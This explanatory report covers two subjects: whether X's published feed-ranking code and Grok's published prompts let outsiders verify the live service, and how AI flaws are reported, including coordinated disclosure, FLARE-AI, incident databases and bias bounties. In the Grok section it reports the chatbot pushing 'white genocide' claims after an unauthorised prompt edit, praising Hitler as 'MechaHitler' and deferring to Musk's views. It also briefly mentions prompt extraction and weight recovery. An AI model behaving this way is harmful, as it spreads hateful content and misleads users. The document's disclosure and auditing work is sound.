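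## Comparing published code with the running service at X and Grok

France's family-benefits agency published a formula that anyone can apply to an imaginary household. X (formerly Twitter) has published far more code, yet nobody outside the company can use it to reliably predict which of two posts a given person will see first. X has filled some of the gaps in the code since its first release in 2023, but outsiders still can't confirm that the service runs the published code.

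### The 2023 release and the ranking formula

X's first code release, on 31 March 2023, covered the For You feed, the default page, which mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from accounts they don't follow. In a post quoted by Bekavac and Mayer (2026), Musk promised that anyone interested would be able to work out "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see.

When someone opens the feed, a program gathers a pool of posts, and machine-learning models predict how that person would react to each one. The program multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results:

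Score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + …

Posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed, subject to filters and later adjustments. The real sum has many more terms, including some with negative weights for reactions such as reporting a post, but two are enough to show why the weights matter.

Suppose the model predicts that a user has a 0.10 chance of liking post A and a 0.01 chance of replying to it. For post B, the chances are 0.04 and 0.03. If a reply counts as 27 likes, B scores 0.04 + 27 × 0.03 = 0.85 and A scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.37, so B comes first. If a reply counts as one like, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.07, so A comes first. B comes first only if a reply counts as more than three likes. Someone who has all the code except the weights on likes and replies can't tell which of these posts the user will see first.

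The figure of 27 comes from the README (an explanatory file) of a companion repository that X published in 2023. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, an analysis on a personal website, gives the weights as 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, which makes a reply worth 27 likes. Bekavac and Mayer cite the researcher Sol Messing for the same ratio, and for a ratio of 150 when the post's author engages with the reply.

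Journalists sometimes confuse the units. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that a reply was worth 27 retweets, and that a reply that drew a response from the post's author was worth 75. A retweet had a weight of 1, so the figure of 75 is right, but an ordinary reply was worth only 13.5 retweets.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, considered these weights the most important thing the company had revealed. In an analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he pointed out that they weren't in the code. The company changed them often, so it kept them outside the code and had to publish them separately. It updated the public file once within days of the release.

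The company did not publish the trained models or the data on users' past behaviour, which would have violated users' privacy. It also withheld most of the training code for the classifiers that detect rule-breaking posts, because it feared people would use the code to evade detection. Narayanan thought this a significant omission, since platforms increasingly push borderline posts down the feed without telling anyone.

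The code showed that the company multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by four for viewers who followed them and by two for everyone else. The effect on readership depended on where a post already ranked, so subscribers did not necessarily get two to four times as many readers. Doubling the score of a post already at the top doesn't raise its rank, while a small increase can bring a post into the feed that would otherwise just miss it.

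Readers also found labels that marked posts by Musk, by Democrats and by Republicans. The company's engineers said the labels were only for statistics and didn't affect the ranking. They removed the labels soon after the release because readers had found them.

Some accounts announced that they had discovered the ranking weights when they had actually found settings for a search tool, as Messing explained in an article for New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP). One critic quoted by Fortune (2023) dismissed the release as "a political declaration in the form of a GitHub repo".

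### Tracing the September 2025 code backwards

Musk had promised regular updates. The repository's history shows two substantial updates to X's 2023 code, in July 2023 and September 2025, although Social Media Today claims that X never updated it. The September 2025 update added 65,319 lines in a single change. Many of them connected the feed to Grok, the large language model made by Musk's AI company, xAI.

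In November 2026, Bekavac and Mayer published an audit of this September 2025 version. Such audits are rare. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 studies of algorithms, only one of which examined source code directly, and that study was not about a recommender system.

The repository has about 615,000 lines, too many to read from beginning to end. The auditors therefore started with the finished feed and worked backwards, in five steps:

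1. They listed the components that X's public statements described as live or new, such as Grok's labels for posts.
2. They opened the code that assembles the feed and followed its connections to each of those components.
3. They checked whether the current feed could reach each component, and set aside code that nothing used.
4. They traced every piece of information that a component relied on until they found its source or the trail left the repository.
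5. They classified each component by how much of it an outsider could inspect, and recorded every missing piece as a dead end.

| Class | What an outsider can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I: fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The rule that drops posts older than 48 hours |
| II: parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values in use | The factor that lowers the scores of strangers' posts |
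| III: interface only | A request to another system, and what comes back | The component that fetches Grok's labels |
| IV: opaque | A name | The internal list of "evergreen" posts |

A single post can pass through several classes. Suppose X is considering whether to show a paying subscriber's reply to someone who doesn't follow the subscriber. An outsider can see that the reply must be less than 48 hours old. A model then predicts 15 possible reactions, and the program combines the predictions using weights, but neither the model nor the weights are in the repository. Two factors reduce the score, one because the post is a reply and the other because it comes from a stranger. Each factor is 0.75 by default, so together they leave about 56% of the score, but X can replace either value on the live service without changing the code.

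Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the published code depended on something missing. The missing parts included the ranking models, the prompts and definitions behind Grok's labels, and the process that decides which posts are "evergreen" and get extra chances to be recommended. The 30 ranking weights were also missing. The code set each weight to zero by default, which would have given every post the same base score if the service had used those values.

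The check for unused code prevented many false findings. X had rebuilt the feed in 2025 but left parts of the 2023 version in place, and those parts referred to 36 settings that the repository no longer defined. All 36 were in the July 2023 version, including the old ranking weights and filters against "competitor" accounts and web addresses. Without the check, an auditor might have accused X of hiding a filter that the new feed didn't use.

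The same check changed the answer to whether paying for a subscription increases an author's reach. The explicit boosts for subscribers were gone or were in code that no longer ran, but the ranking model still received the author's subscriber status as an input. The model could have learned to raise or lower subscribers' posts, and finding out which would require testing it.

The auditors also found that Grok could attach 13 labels or other annotations to each post, including one for the post's political inclination, with values such as left, right and neutral. According to a comment in the code, X used this label only for statistics and it did not affect recommendations. The published code was consistent with the comment, since no filter, scoring factor or model input used the label. But the code could record how many left, right and neutral posts it had shown to each identified user. That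 logging was off by default, and the auditors could not determine whether X had switched it on or what other systems did with the counts.

Releasing more code would not have shown how Grok assigned its labels. The repository didn't define "spam", "low quality" or "slop", because the model made those judgements. Bekavac and Mayer warn that even an auditor with Grok's prompts and weights might get a different label for the same post, since a language model's answers can vary. An auditor would therefore also need the labels X stored when it served the posts.

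These findings concern the released code, not the behaviour of the service, so the audit can't show which features were turned on or how often they affected anyone. It also doesn't cover the rewritten repository that X started in January 2026. The audit had begun before then, and X's help pages still pointed to the old repository.

### What X added in 2026

On 10 January 2026, Musk promised to publish the new algorithm within seven days and to publish it again every four weeks with notes on what had changed, according to PPC Land (2026). X announced the release on 20 January. On that schedule, four more releases should have followed by mid-May, but a copy of the repository from the 15 May release contains only three commits, including the first.

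The January code was in one way less informative than the 2023 release, because X withheld the ranking weights "for security reasons". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that the code was "redacted" and gave only a pretence of transparency, because nobody could use it for an audit. Another researcher, Ruggero Lazzaroni, complained that X had released the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needed.

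Lazzaroni also said that the 2023 version scored posts by counting their likes and shares, whereas the new one used a Grok-like model to predict them. That exaggerates the change, since the 2023 formula already used predicted probabilities. But the new model had taken over many decisions that used to follow rules engineers wrote by hand. In the description published with the code, X (2026) says it removed "every single hand-engineered feature". Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, from a media research institute in Hamburg, questioned whether the code would clarify much when Grok's role in ranking was so uncertain.

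In May, X partly answered Lazzaroni's complaint by adding a small trained model so that outsiders could run the ranking process from start to finish. Running it is useful for finding programming errors but can't show how the live model would rank the same posts, because a smaller model with different weights may make different predictions.

The release of 13 August 2026 was much larger. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a TechCrunch report that the codebase had grown by a factor of 10 to 15. X published the ranking weights, more of its settings and the systems that filter out posts. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, expected people to be "fairly shocked" by how much it had released.

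JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walkthrough of the code, lists some of the new weights. Among the roughly sixty predictions the model now makes for each post, a like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and copying a link to the post 20. A reply therefore counts as much as ten likes, and in the example above, post B would score 0.34 and post A 0.20.

X makes an exception for original posts by people who follow the user and whom the user follows back. It adds 15 to the weight of a reply to such a post, which makes the reply worth 40 likes. If both posts in the example came from such people, B would score higher, 1.24 to 0.50. The ordinary ratio alone doesn't show that X values replies less than it did in 2023, when a reply was worth 27 likes, because both the models and the rest of the formula have changed.

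People have misread the weights even though they are public. A report has a weight of −234 and a like has a weight of 0.5. The formula multiplies the report weight by the chance that this particular viewer will report the post, not by the number of reports it has received. A 0.01% chance of a report lowers the score by 0.0234, about as much as a 4.7% chance of a like raises it. Some users instead divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports may still affect a post in other ways, for example through moderation.

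The August code also shows that X applies two sets of visibility rules. Posts from accounts a user follows skip 26 of the checks that X applies to posts from strangers, so X can hide a post from one person and show it to another. This matters for complaints about "shadowbanning" (restricting someone's posts without telling them) because the author's followers may see nothing unusual.

Compared with the gaps that Bekavac and Mayer found in the older code, the August release clearly closes one and narrows others.

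| Missing in September 2025 | Position after August 2026 |
|---|---|
| The ranking weights | X has published values for its new formula |
| Which optional features are on | X has published many settings, but outsiders can't compare them with the live service |
| The trained ranking model | Outsiders have a small demonstration model, not the live one |
| The prompts behind Grok's labels | X still withholds them |

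X has also blanked out several cutoffs that determine how severe a problem must be before a filter acts. Some other gaps concern older parts of the system that the rewritten feed may not need, such as a reputation score for accounts. Someone would have to repeat the backwards trace on the new repository to find out which gaps remain and whether X has introduced others.

Alongside the code, X introduced a tool called Under the Hood. Users who posted at least ten times in the past month can download a file of any labels that X applied to their account or posts during that month and that might limit their reach. X first tested the tool on randomly selected accounts that were at least a year old. Coleman suggested giving the file and the source code to a language model and asking what had affected a post. Unlike the code alone, the file provides evidence about how X treated a particular person,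 though the user has to trust X to list every label.

Coleman also said X's engineers would consider pull requests. In an ordinary open-source project, a contributor can run the program and show that a change improves it. Someone who proposes a new ranking rule for X can't test it on the live model or real users, so X would have to do that testing, which is the most important part of the review.

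### What studies of the feed have found

Researchers can study the feed without its code by recording what it shows people. Twitter's study of seven countries found that the algorithm boosted the mainstream right more than the left in six of them, and a later experiment found that engagement-based ranking favoured hostile posts about opposing groups. Bekavac and Mayer, who summarise this work, argue that code could help explain these effects. A political skew, for instance, might come from the choice of candidate posts, the ranking weights or the boosts for paying subscribers.

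*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026) describes a newer study of this kind, published in August in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American X users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. The participants answered questions about 19 values, such as tolerance and dominance, and installed a browser extension that recorded their For You feed and their Following feed, which contains only posts from accounts they follow.

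The researchers compared the values expressed in the posts with those each user claimed to hold. Posts from followed accounts tended to fit the user's values, while the algorithm tended to amplify posts that conflicted with them.

Replies seem to be an important part of the explanation. They made up only 6.8% of the participants' interactions, but people often replied to posts they disagreed with, and the algorithm appeared to learn more from replies than from more common reactions. The pattern was stronger for Democrats. Ziv Epstein, the first author, didn't know whether this was because X had more right-wing content or because Democrats were more inclined to argue with it.

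According to Gault, likes and reposts mostly brought people more of the same content, and the meaningful conflict with their values appeared in replies. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) therefore goes too far in saying that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

The published weights show how such a small share of interactions could have a large effect. Suppose all the other interactions were likes and the model's predictions were accurate on average. Replies would then contribute 6.8% of the total score if each counted as one like, about 42% if each counted as ten, as in the August 2026 code, and about 66% if each counted as 27, as in 2023. Nobody outside X knows which weight applied in autumn 2024, when the researchers collected their data.

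The study was observational, so it can't establish that the weight on replies caused the mismatch. X could test this by ranking the same pool of posts with several weights and comparing the results. Outsiders would need the live model and the users' histories to do the same. The researchers built a browser extension that reorders a person's feed according to their stated values, though Epstein acknowledges that it could show people only what they already agree with.

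Output data can also be hard to interpret when the outside world changes at the same time. Readers on Slashdot argued about research showing that views of Musk's posts rose by 138% after he endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024. Some took this as evidence that X had boosted him. Others replied that the endorsement was major news and would have attracted readers anyway. A record of the code and settings X was using that month could help settle the question in a way that a release from 2026 can't.

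### The check that X promised

On 15 July 2026, Musk promised to publish the entire codebase of X "with no exceptions" once the company had checked it for security flaws. He also said that X would invite outside reviewers to examine the running system and confirm that it used the published code (Hutchinson, *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, 2026). He repeated the promise of an outside audit on 25 July. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 noted that X had not yet named any auditors or explained how the audit would work (*马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任*, 2026).

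There is no sign that anyone has checked the published code against the running service. The August release covered the For You feed and its filters, not the whole codebase. Pensler mentions in *Auf GitHub* that unnamed researchers saw the code before X published it, but reading the code can't show what X's servers are running. X's August announcement didn't name an auditor or report a result.

For a proper check, the reviewers would have to build the program from the published code, compare it with the one on X's servers, compare the settings, and obtain the live model. In the 2025 version, X could give different settings to different groups of users as an experiment, so checking one user's feed would not have been enough.

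A confirmed match between the published code and the running service would also go out of date quickly. In 2023, Musk said that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, so X would have to allow repeated checks, preferably without warning. Cryptographic methods can prove which program a computer is running, but Musk's promise, as reported, did not mention them.

Until then, outsiders can test only small parts of the code against what they see. According to JOPR, the August version puts suggestions of accounts to follow in sixth place and lets a feed contain 35 posts from the ranking system. If many users consistently saw something else, the live service would probably be using different code or settings. But a match would be very weak evidence about ranking, because X could put the suggestions in sixth place and still boost any authors it chose.

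Researchers may be able to request some of the missing evidence under the EU's Digital Services Act. They can use Bekavac and Mayer's list of dead ends to ask for a named setting or a sample of stored labels instead of a general explanation of the algorithm.

### Grok's published prompts

Grok is also a chatbot that answers questions in public on X, and reading its system prompts takes far less skill than reading the feed's code.

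On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to questions about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to the prompt, telling Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

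Outsiders could see in the repository a dated history of the changes that xAI chose to publish. In early July, it showed a new instruction that Grok should not shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and another instruction to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X. xAI deleted posts and, according to the public history, removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims.

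The timing suggested that this instruction was the cause, but xAI gave a different explanation a few days later. It said that a change to other code, which ran before the model received a user's post, had accidentally restored old instructions for about 16 hours. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so in a thread full of extremists it would have imitated them.

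This explanation is plausible, and the two sets of instructions may have reinforced each other. Outsiders couldn't test the explanation because xAI had published prompts but not the surrounding code or a record of the instructions behind each reply. Anyone relying on the public history would have found a suspicious change but missed the one xAI blamed.

The history was more useful later that month. Users had noticed that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI changed the prompt to tell Grok to rely on its own analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI, and published the change. Users could read the new instruction and ask the same questions again to see whether it worked.

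A prompt history also leaves out what a model learns in training. In a June 2025 post that Bekavac and Mayer list, Musk invited X users to send in "divisive facts" for training Grok. If such material made Grok more extreme, its prompts could have stayed the same.

Users can sometimes get a chatbot to repeat its prompt and compare the result with the published version. This test is weak because the chatbot may omit or invent lines, but users can't run even this test on the feed. Grok labels posts using a separate set of prompts, which X still withholds. Those prompts would show what X tells Grok to treat as spam.

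## Public issue tracking, flaw reports and bias bounties

Someone who finds a fault in an AI system has to report it to someone who can fix it. Open-source projects use public issue trackers for this, which work well for most software bugs. But some faults in AI models don't suit a tracker, so researchers and companies have tried special reporting forms, public databases and prize competitions.

### How a tracker handles a software bug

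Suppose a hospital uses an open-source program to transcribe recorded consultations, and the program crashes on any recording longer than an hour. A technician opens an issue on GitHub that gives the program's version, the steps that cause the crash and the error message. Anyone can comment, and another user soon writes that the crash doesn't happen on a computer with more memory.

A maintainer reproduces the fault by following the technician's steps. The maintainer then triages the issue, which means deciding how urgent it is and who should deal with it. The maintainer labels it as a bug and assigns it to a developer, who finds that the program loads the whole recording into memory at once. The developer changes the program to load ten minutes at a time and adds a test with a two-hour recording. The maintainer merges the change and closes the issue. The discussion stays online, so the next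 person with the same crash can find out which release fixes it.

A public tracker can also warn people of an attack. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2025) describes an attack that hid a cryptocurrency miner in Ultralytics, a package for image recognition. Users noticed a discrepancy in the published package and opened an issue. Developers of other programs that relied on Ultralytics then found the miner running and opened issues too. The main thread drew more than 150 interactions as people diagnosed the attack and shared ways to deal with it. Formal vulnerability databases, by contrast, can take up to 392 days to disclose a flaw.

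### Why AI flaws fit badly

Suppose the hospital's program occasionally adds a sentence that nobody said, rather than crashing. If this happens in 2% of attempts, a maintainer who processes the same recording ten times has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of seeing nothing wrong.

There may also be no line of code to fix, because the extra sentence comes from the model's weights. The program's maintainers could add a filter that deletes any text the model produces during silence, but only someone who can retrain the model can stop it from producing that text, and retraining is slow.

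It is also hard to know when to close the issue. Suppose a retrained model transcribes the recording correctly 100 times in a row. The old model would have done the same about 13% of the time. Even 300 correct transcriptions would show only that the error rate is probably below 1%.

An issue in one project's tracker doesn't alert the developers of other products, even though dozens of them may use the same model and models from different companies can share a flaw.

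### What people report

For *What Do Users Ask in Open-Source AI Repositories?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 24,953 GitHub issues from 576 repositories that accompanied AI research papers. In a sample of 384 issues, the most common subjects were errors while running the code (23%) and unclear instructions (20%). Maintainers had closed 67.5% of all the issues, half of them within four days. Issues with code samples and longer descriptions were more likely to be closed. So were issues with a label or an assigned developer, but fewer than 8% of the repositories used labels and fewer than 6% assigned issues to anyone. A closed issue isn't always fixed, since maintainers also close issues they can't reproduce or don't intend to fix.

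People who use finished models rarely bring up bias. For *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) read 662 discussion threads about 38 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Access and licensing came up 137 times, and trouble running a model 121 times. Bias and content moderation together came up four times. The true number may be somewhat higher, because the team excluded models whose discussions were mostly political or non-technical.

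This doesn't mean that the models are rarely biased. Most people on Hugging Face want to get a model working, and many of the people a biased model harms have never heard of the site. They usually can't see the bias either. A rejected job applicant, for example, sees only one decision, and it takes many to show that a model prefers men.

Security problems come up far more often. Nguyen and his co-authors used a classifier to find 312,868 security-related posts on GitHub and Hugging Face. Only 320 of these cited a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known vulnerability. But this gap exaggerates how many vulnerabilities go unrecorded, because the study counted crashes caused by incompatible software as security issues, and about 13% of the posts the team checked by hand were false alarms.

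The team also read 753 posts closely and counted each type of problem and solution in them.

| Where the problem or solution lies | Problems | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The system and its software | 945 | 369 |
| Outside tools and services | 339 | 289 |
| The model | 164 | 33 |
| The data | 77 | 6 |

These figures aren't repair rates, because one solution can address several problems and a software change can compensate for a fault in the model. Still, people offered far fewer solutions for models and data than for software. For models, they mainly suggested better prompts and filters, which don't change the weights.

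### When to report in public

Attackers can read public issues too, so people who find vulnerabilities usually choose coordinated disclosure, in which they report the flaw to the developer privately and publish it after a fix or a deadline. Without a deadline, a company could keep the flaw secret and never repair it.

Secrecy is harder to justify for many other AI flaws. An attacker gains little from learning that a hiring model prefers men, whereas applicants and employers need to know. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in August 2026, the non-profit AI tester Transluce treats a flaw as a security vulnerability if people widely agree that it is undesirable, attackers could soon do real harm with it, and a specific fix is feasible. Transluce generally tells the developer about such flaws first and publishes within 60 days. It decides case by case how to handle behavioural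 flaws such as flattery, deception and hate speech, considering whether the developer is likely to fix the flaw if publication is delayed and whether the public would be safer knowing about it.

Whether a flaw can be fixed should matter most in deciding whether to delay publication, because a delay mainly gives developers time to fix it. Developers of open-weight models can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, so a delay protects few users, but publishing the details may give attackers a method that works for years. Transluce may therefore withhold the most dangerous details, especially for open-weight models.

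Some evidence suggests that publicity gets behavioural flaws fixed. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that three companies' programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph made most of their mistakes on dark-skinned women. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji retested the programs, all three had improved, with error rates for dark-skinned women of 17% or lower. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had rates of 31% and 23%. Some of the improvement might have happened anyway, but the difference between the named and unnamed companies suggests that public criticism helped.

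AI tools strain coordinated disclosure by finding flaws faster than people can discuss them. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, a post for the software company Red Hat, Fox (2026) argues that the process must still depend on people and trust. In *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, Zorz (2026) reports that OpenAI's five-stage plan for handling AI-found flaws lets maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. The plan draws on the handling of the PHP flaws, news of which leaked before the fixes were out. In June, the Linux Foundation (2026) and a group of large companies announced Akrites, which gives critical open-source projects a shared response team and a single disclosure process.

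### FLARE-AI

People who find an AI flaw often don't know whom to tell. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) called for a standard report, protection for researchers who act in good faith, rewards for finding flaws, and a centre to pass reports to everyone affected. FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system launched on 1 July 2026, implements part of that proposal.

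In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems from AI companies, security bodies and incident databases before designing their own. Three allowed anonymous reports, nine had a way to make reports public, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The shortest form, one of OpenAI's, had seven fields, and the longest, for a database of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Developers told the team they needed to know the model's version and how the user had reached it, because a model such as Claude is available both on Anthropic's website and inside other companies' products. Most forms asked only for the model's name.

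Each AI company's form accepted reports only about that company's own systems, and there was little evidence that the companies shared these reports with competitors. A researcher who wanted to warn a dozen organisations about the same flaw could spend a day or more filling in forms, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted more detail. Security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found. In response to the experts' comments, the team made contact details optional and used separate questions for harm to individuals and harm to society. A model that flatters its users, for example, may do little harm to each person but a great deal across millions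 of people.

The finished form has eight steps and begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the form stops and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.

FLARE-AI uses the other two answers to classify the report as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard, and to select the next questions. The reporter names the system, selects the kinds of harm involved and describes what happened. They can also explain how to reproduce the flaw, attach evidence and state whether they plan to publish. A report has at most 30 fields, of which only six are required.

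In the last step, FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the reporter's answers, and the reporter chooses among them or just downloads the report. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy. Each report is in a standard format that recipients' software can read and sort.

The paper's sample report describes how a researcher combined two ordinary features of OpenAI's service to recover the final layer of weights from two of its models. The choice of recipients matters because any other company with the same features would also need to see the report.

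At launch, FLARE-AI could deliver reports to only a few organisations. An important one is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which handles software vulnerabilities that affect several companies. Its staff will review reports from FLARE-AI, contact the affected companies where necessary and issue CVE numbers, according to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. A company that receives a report doesn't have to act on it. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether FLARE-AI increases reporting or speeds up the response.

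The US government has a programme called Gold Eagle to coordinate the response to vulnerabilities that AI finds. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts called the government's promises overblown but said the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

### Incident and vulnerability databases

Several databases record AI failures across many companies. The AI Incident Database gathers news reports of harm, and the AIAAIC Repository, which independent researchers started, covers controversies as well. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) also accepts reports of faults that haven't yet hurt anyone. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, which catalogues attacks on AI systems. The cybersecurity agency CISA takes reports of security incidents, mainly from government and critical infrastructure.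 The table gives Longpre and colleagues' findings on these databases and on the CERT Coordination Center.

| Where the report goes | What it covers | Can reports become public? | Does it share reports with affected companies or other bodies? | Fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Harm reported in the news | Yes | No | 19 |
| AIAAIC Repository | Incidents and controversies | Yes | No | 10 |
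| AVID | Vulnerabilities, failures and harms | Yes | No | 13–19 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attacks on AI systems | No | Yes | 53 |
| CISA | Security incidents | No | Yes | 28–45 |
| CERT Coordination Center | Vulnerabilities in software, including AI | Yes | Yes | 23–29 |

None of the three public AI databases has a process for sending reports to the companies concerned. Their entries can still help researchers spot patterns and warn prospective buyers. But a company usually knows about a failure by the time it has been in the news, so an entry in the AI Incident Database probably adds little pressure to fix it. Research on ordinary software has found that disclosure makes companies release patches sooner, but similar evidence for AI incident databases is lacking.

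Reporting a flaw to the CERT Coordination Center has the most direct connection to getting it fixed, because its staff contact vendors directly. But it handles security flaws, so it is little help to someone who has found a biased hiring model. The wider system of CVE numbers is also under strain. In August 2026, NIST asked for advice on modernising the National Vulnerability Database, which builds on those numbers, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* proposed four structural changes in response.

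Companies may report more if they can do so in confidence. In August 2026, Nvidia, Cisco, Hugging Face and others drafted the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that SAFE would collect AI security incidents and near misses, analyse them and notify those affected. Companies would join voluntarily, whereas some laws now require incident reports. The draft offers no legal protection to companies that disclose damaging details, and Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that its backers are relying on the security industry's habit of sharing information. Collecting near misses is useful because they seldom reach the news, but the public would learn about them only if SAFE or the companies published them.

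### Twitter's image-cropping bounty

A bias bounty pays outsiders to find unfair behaviour in an AI system, much as a bug bounty pays them to find vulnerabilities. Twitter held the first in 2021.

Twitter used a model to crop photographs for previews. The model scored each part of a picture by how likely it was to attract attention, and the program cropped around the highest-scoring part. In 2020, users complained that it favoured white faces over Black ones. Twitter investigated, published its analysis and partly withdrew the tool. It then released the model and the cropping code, and gave contest entrants a week to find harms that its analysis had missed.

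Entrants had to explain each harm and supply code that reproduced it. Four judges scored the entries by type of harm, then multiplied the points according to factors such as severity and the number of people affected (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025, *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*). The prizes totaled $7,000, including $3,500 for the winner.

Bogdan Kulynych, then a doctoral student, won by generating artificial faces and gradually altering them to see which changes raised their scores. Making a face younger, slimmer, lighter-skinned or more feminine tended to raise its score. The company HALT AI came second for showing that the model tended to cut older and disabled people out of group photographs. The third-placed entry showed that the model favoured English text over Arabic. These results went well beyond the original complaints, and Kulynych's method would have been very slow without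 a copy of the model.

The bounty changed little for Twitter's users, because the company had already partly withdrawn the cropping tool. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch welcomed the experiment but pointed out that cropping was relatively unimportant, while the algorithms that ranked posts and targeted advertisements stayed closed. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harmful AI, objected that awarding more points for harms that affected more people discouraged entrants from investigating harms to small groups, such as trans people. About 25 entrants received nothing. The company has not held another public bias bounty.

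### Bias bounties since 2021

Kucenko and colleagues searched for bias bounties in November 2024 and found only five programmes, all American. They searched in English, so they may have missed some.

| Organiser | Start | Task | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 2021 | Find harms in its cropping model | $7,000 |
| Bias Buccaneers | 2022 | Build a model that labels faces by skin tone, gender and age | $16,000 |
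| US Department of Defense | 2024 | Find biased answers from a language model | $24,000 |
| Bugcrowd | 2024 | Test customers' models in private | Depends on the bias |
| Humane Intelligence | 2024 | Three contests using supplied datasets | About $10,000 each |

The public could enter every programme except Bugcrowd's, although the Department of Defense admitted only people in the US. But only Twitter and the Department of Defense asked the public to look for bias in a particular working model, and Twitter was the only company to do this with its own product. Forrester, a market research firm, had predicted that many major companies would offer bias bounties or something similar in 2022.

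Most winners had technical backgrounds, even though the organisers wanted to involve the people whom bias affects. The Department of Defense's bounty required no coding, but its winner, Keith Hoodlet, was a security professional. He found that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men. Humane Intelligence offered beginners' categories and video lessons. These are sensible ways to attract other entrants, but when there are only a few prizes, someone who has never tested a model is still unlikely to win one against professionals.

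Companies may hesitate to offer bias bounties because a bounty might look like an admission of bias, attract false reports, or reveal a fault that they can fix only by retraining the model from scratch on new data. The larger AI companies do pay for reports of vulnerabilities, but many of their programmes exclude bias and other harmful content.

One proposal would make entrants supply a repair along with each report. In a design by Globus-Harris and colleagues, which the review summarises, an entrant identifies a group on which the current model does badly and submits another model that does better on that group. The organiser tests both models on data that the entrants haven't seen. If the new model is better, the system uses it for that group and keeps the old one for everyone else. The overall error rate then falls by:

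Group's share of all cases × (old error rate in the group − new error rate in the group)

If a group makes up 5% of cases and its error rate falls from 30% to 20%, the overall rate falls by half a percentage point. The organiser can base the prize on the size of the group and the size of the improvement, but this would again reward work on larger groups. The method also can't repair bias against people who are missing from the data. In an early trial, 83 students in 36 teams did better when they combined their own analysis with automatic searches than with automatic searches alone.

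### Machine-written reports and contributions

AI has made it much easier to write a report or a pull request, but someone still has to read it. In July 2026, GitHub split its bug bounty into public and private schemes after receiving a large number of AI-generated reports, according to Hale (2026), *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*.

Pull requests cause similar problems. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Another study, of 294 repositories, estimated that the acceptance rate for one-time contributors' pull requests was about 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. If maintainers become warier of strangers, they may also turn away people who have found and fixed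 a real fault.

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people in 31 countries who had experience reviewing code. Most did not reject AI-written changes on principle. They wanted each change to be small, to have a clear reason and evidence that it worked, and to come from a person who would answer questions and take responsibility afterwards.

Many projects now set such conditions in writing. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, analysed 281 policies from popular open-source projects and organisations. Of these, 83.3% allowed or encouraged AI in code contributions and 14.9% banned it. About two-thirds (67.3%) required close human involvement, such as reviewing and testing the code, and 48.8% required contributors to disclose their use of AI. The rules are new and still changing. Of 92 separate policy files the team tracked, 84 dated from 2026, and about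 half had already been revised.

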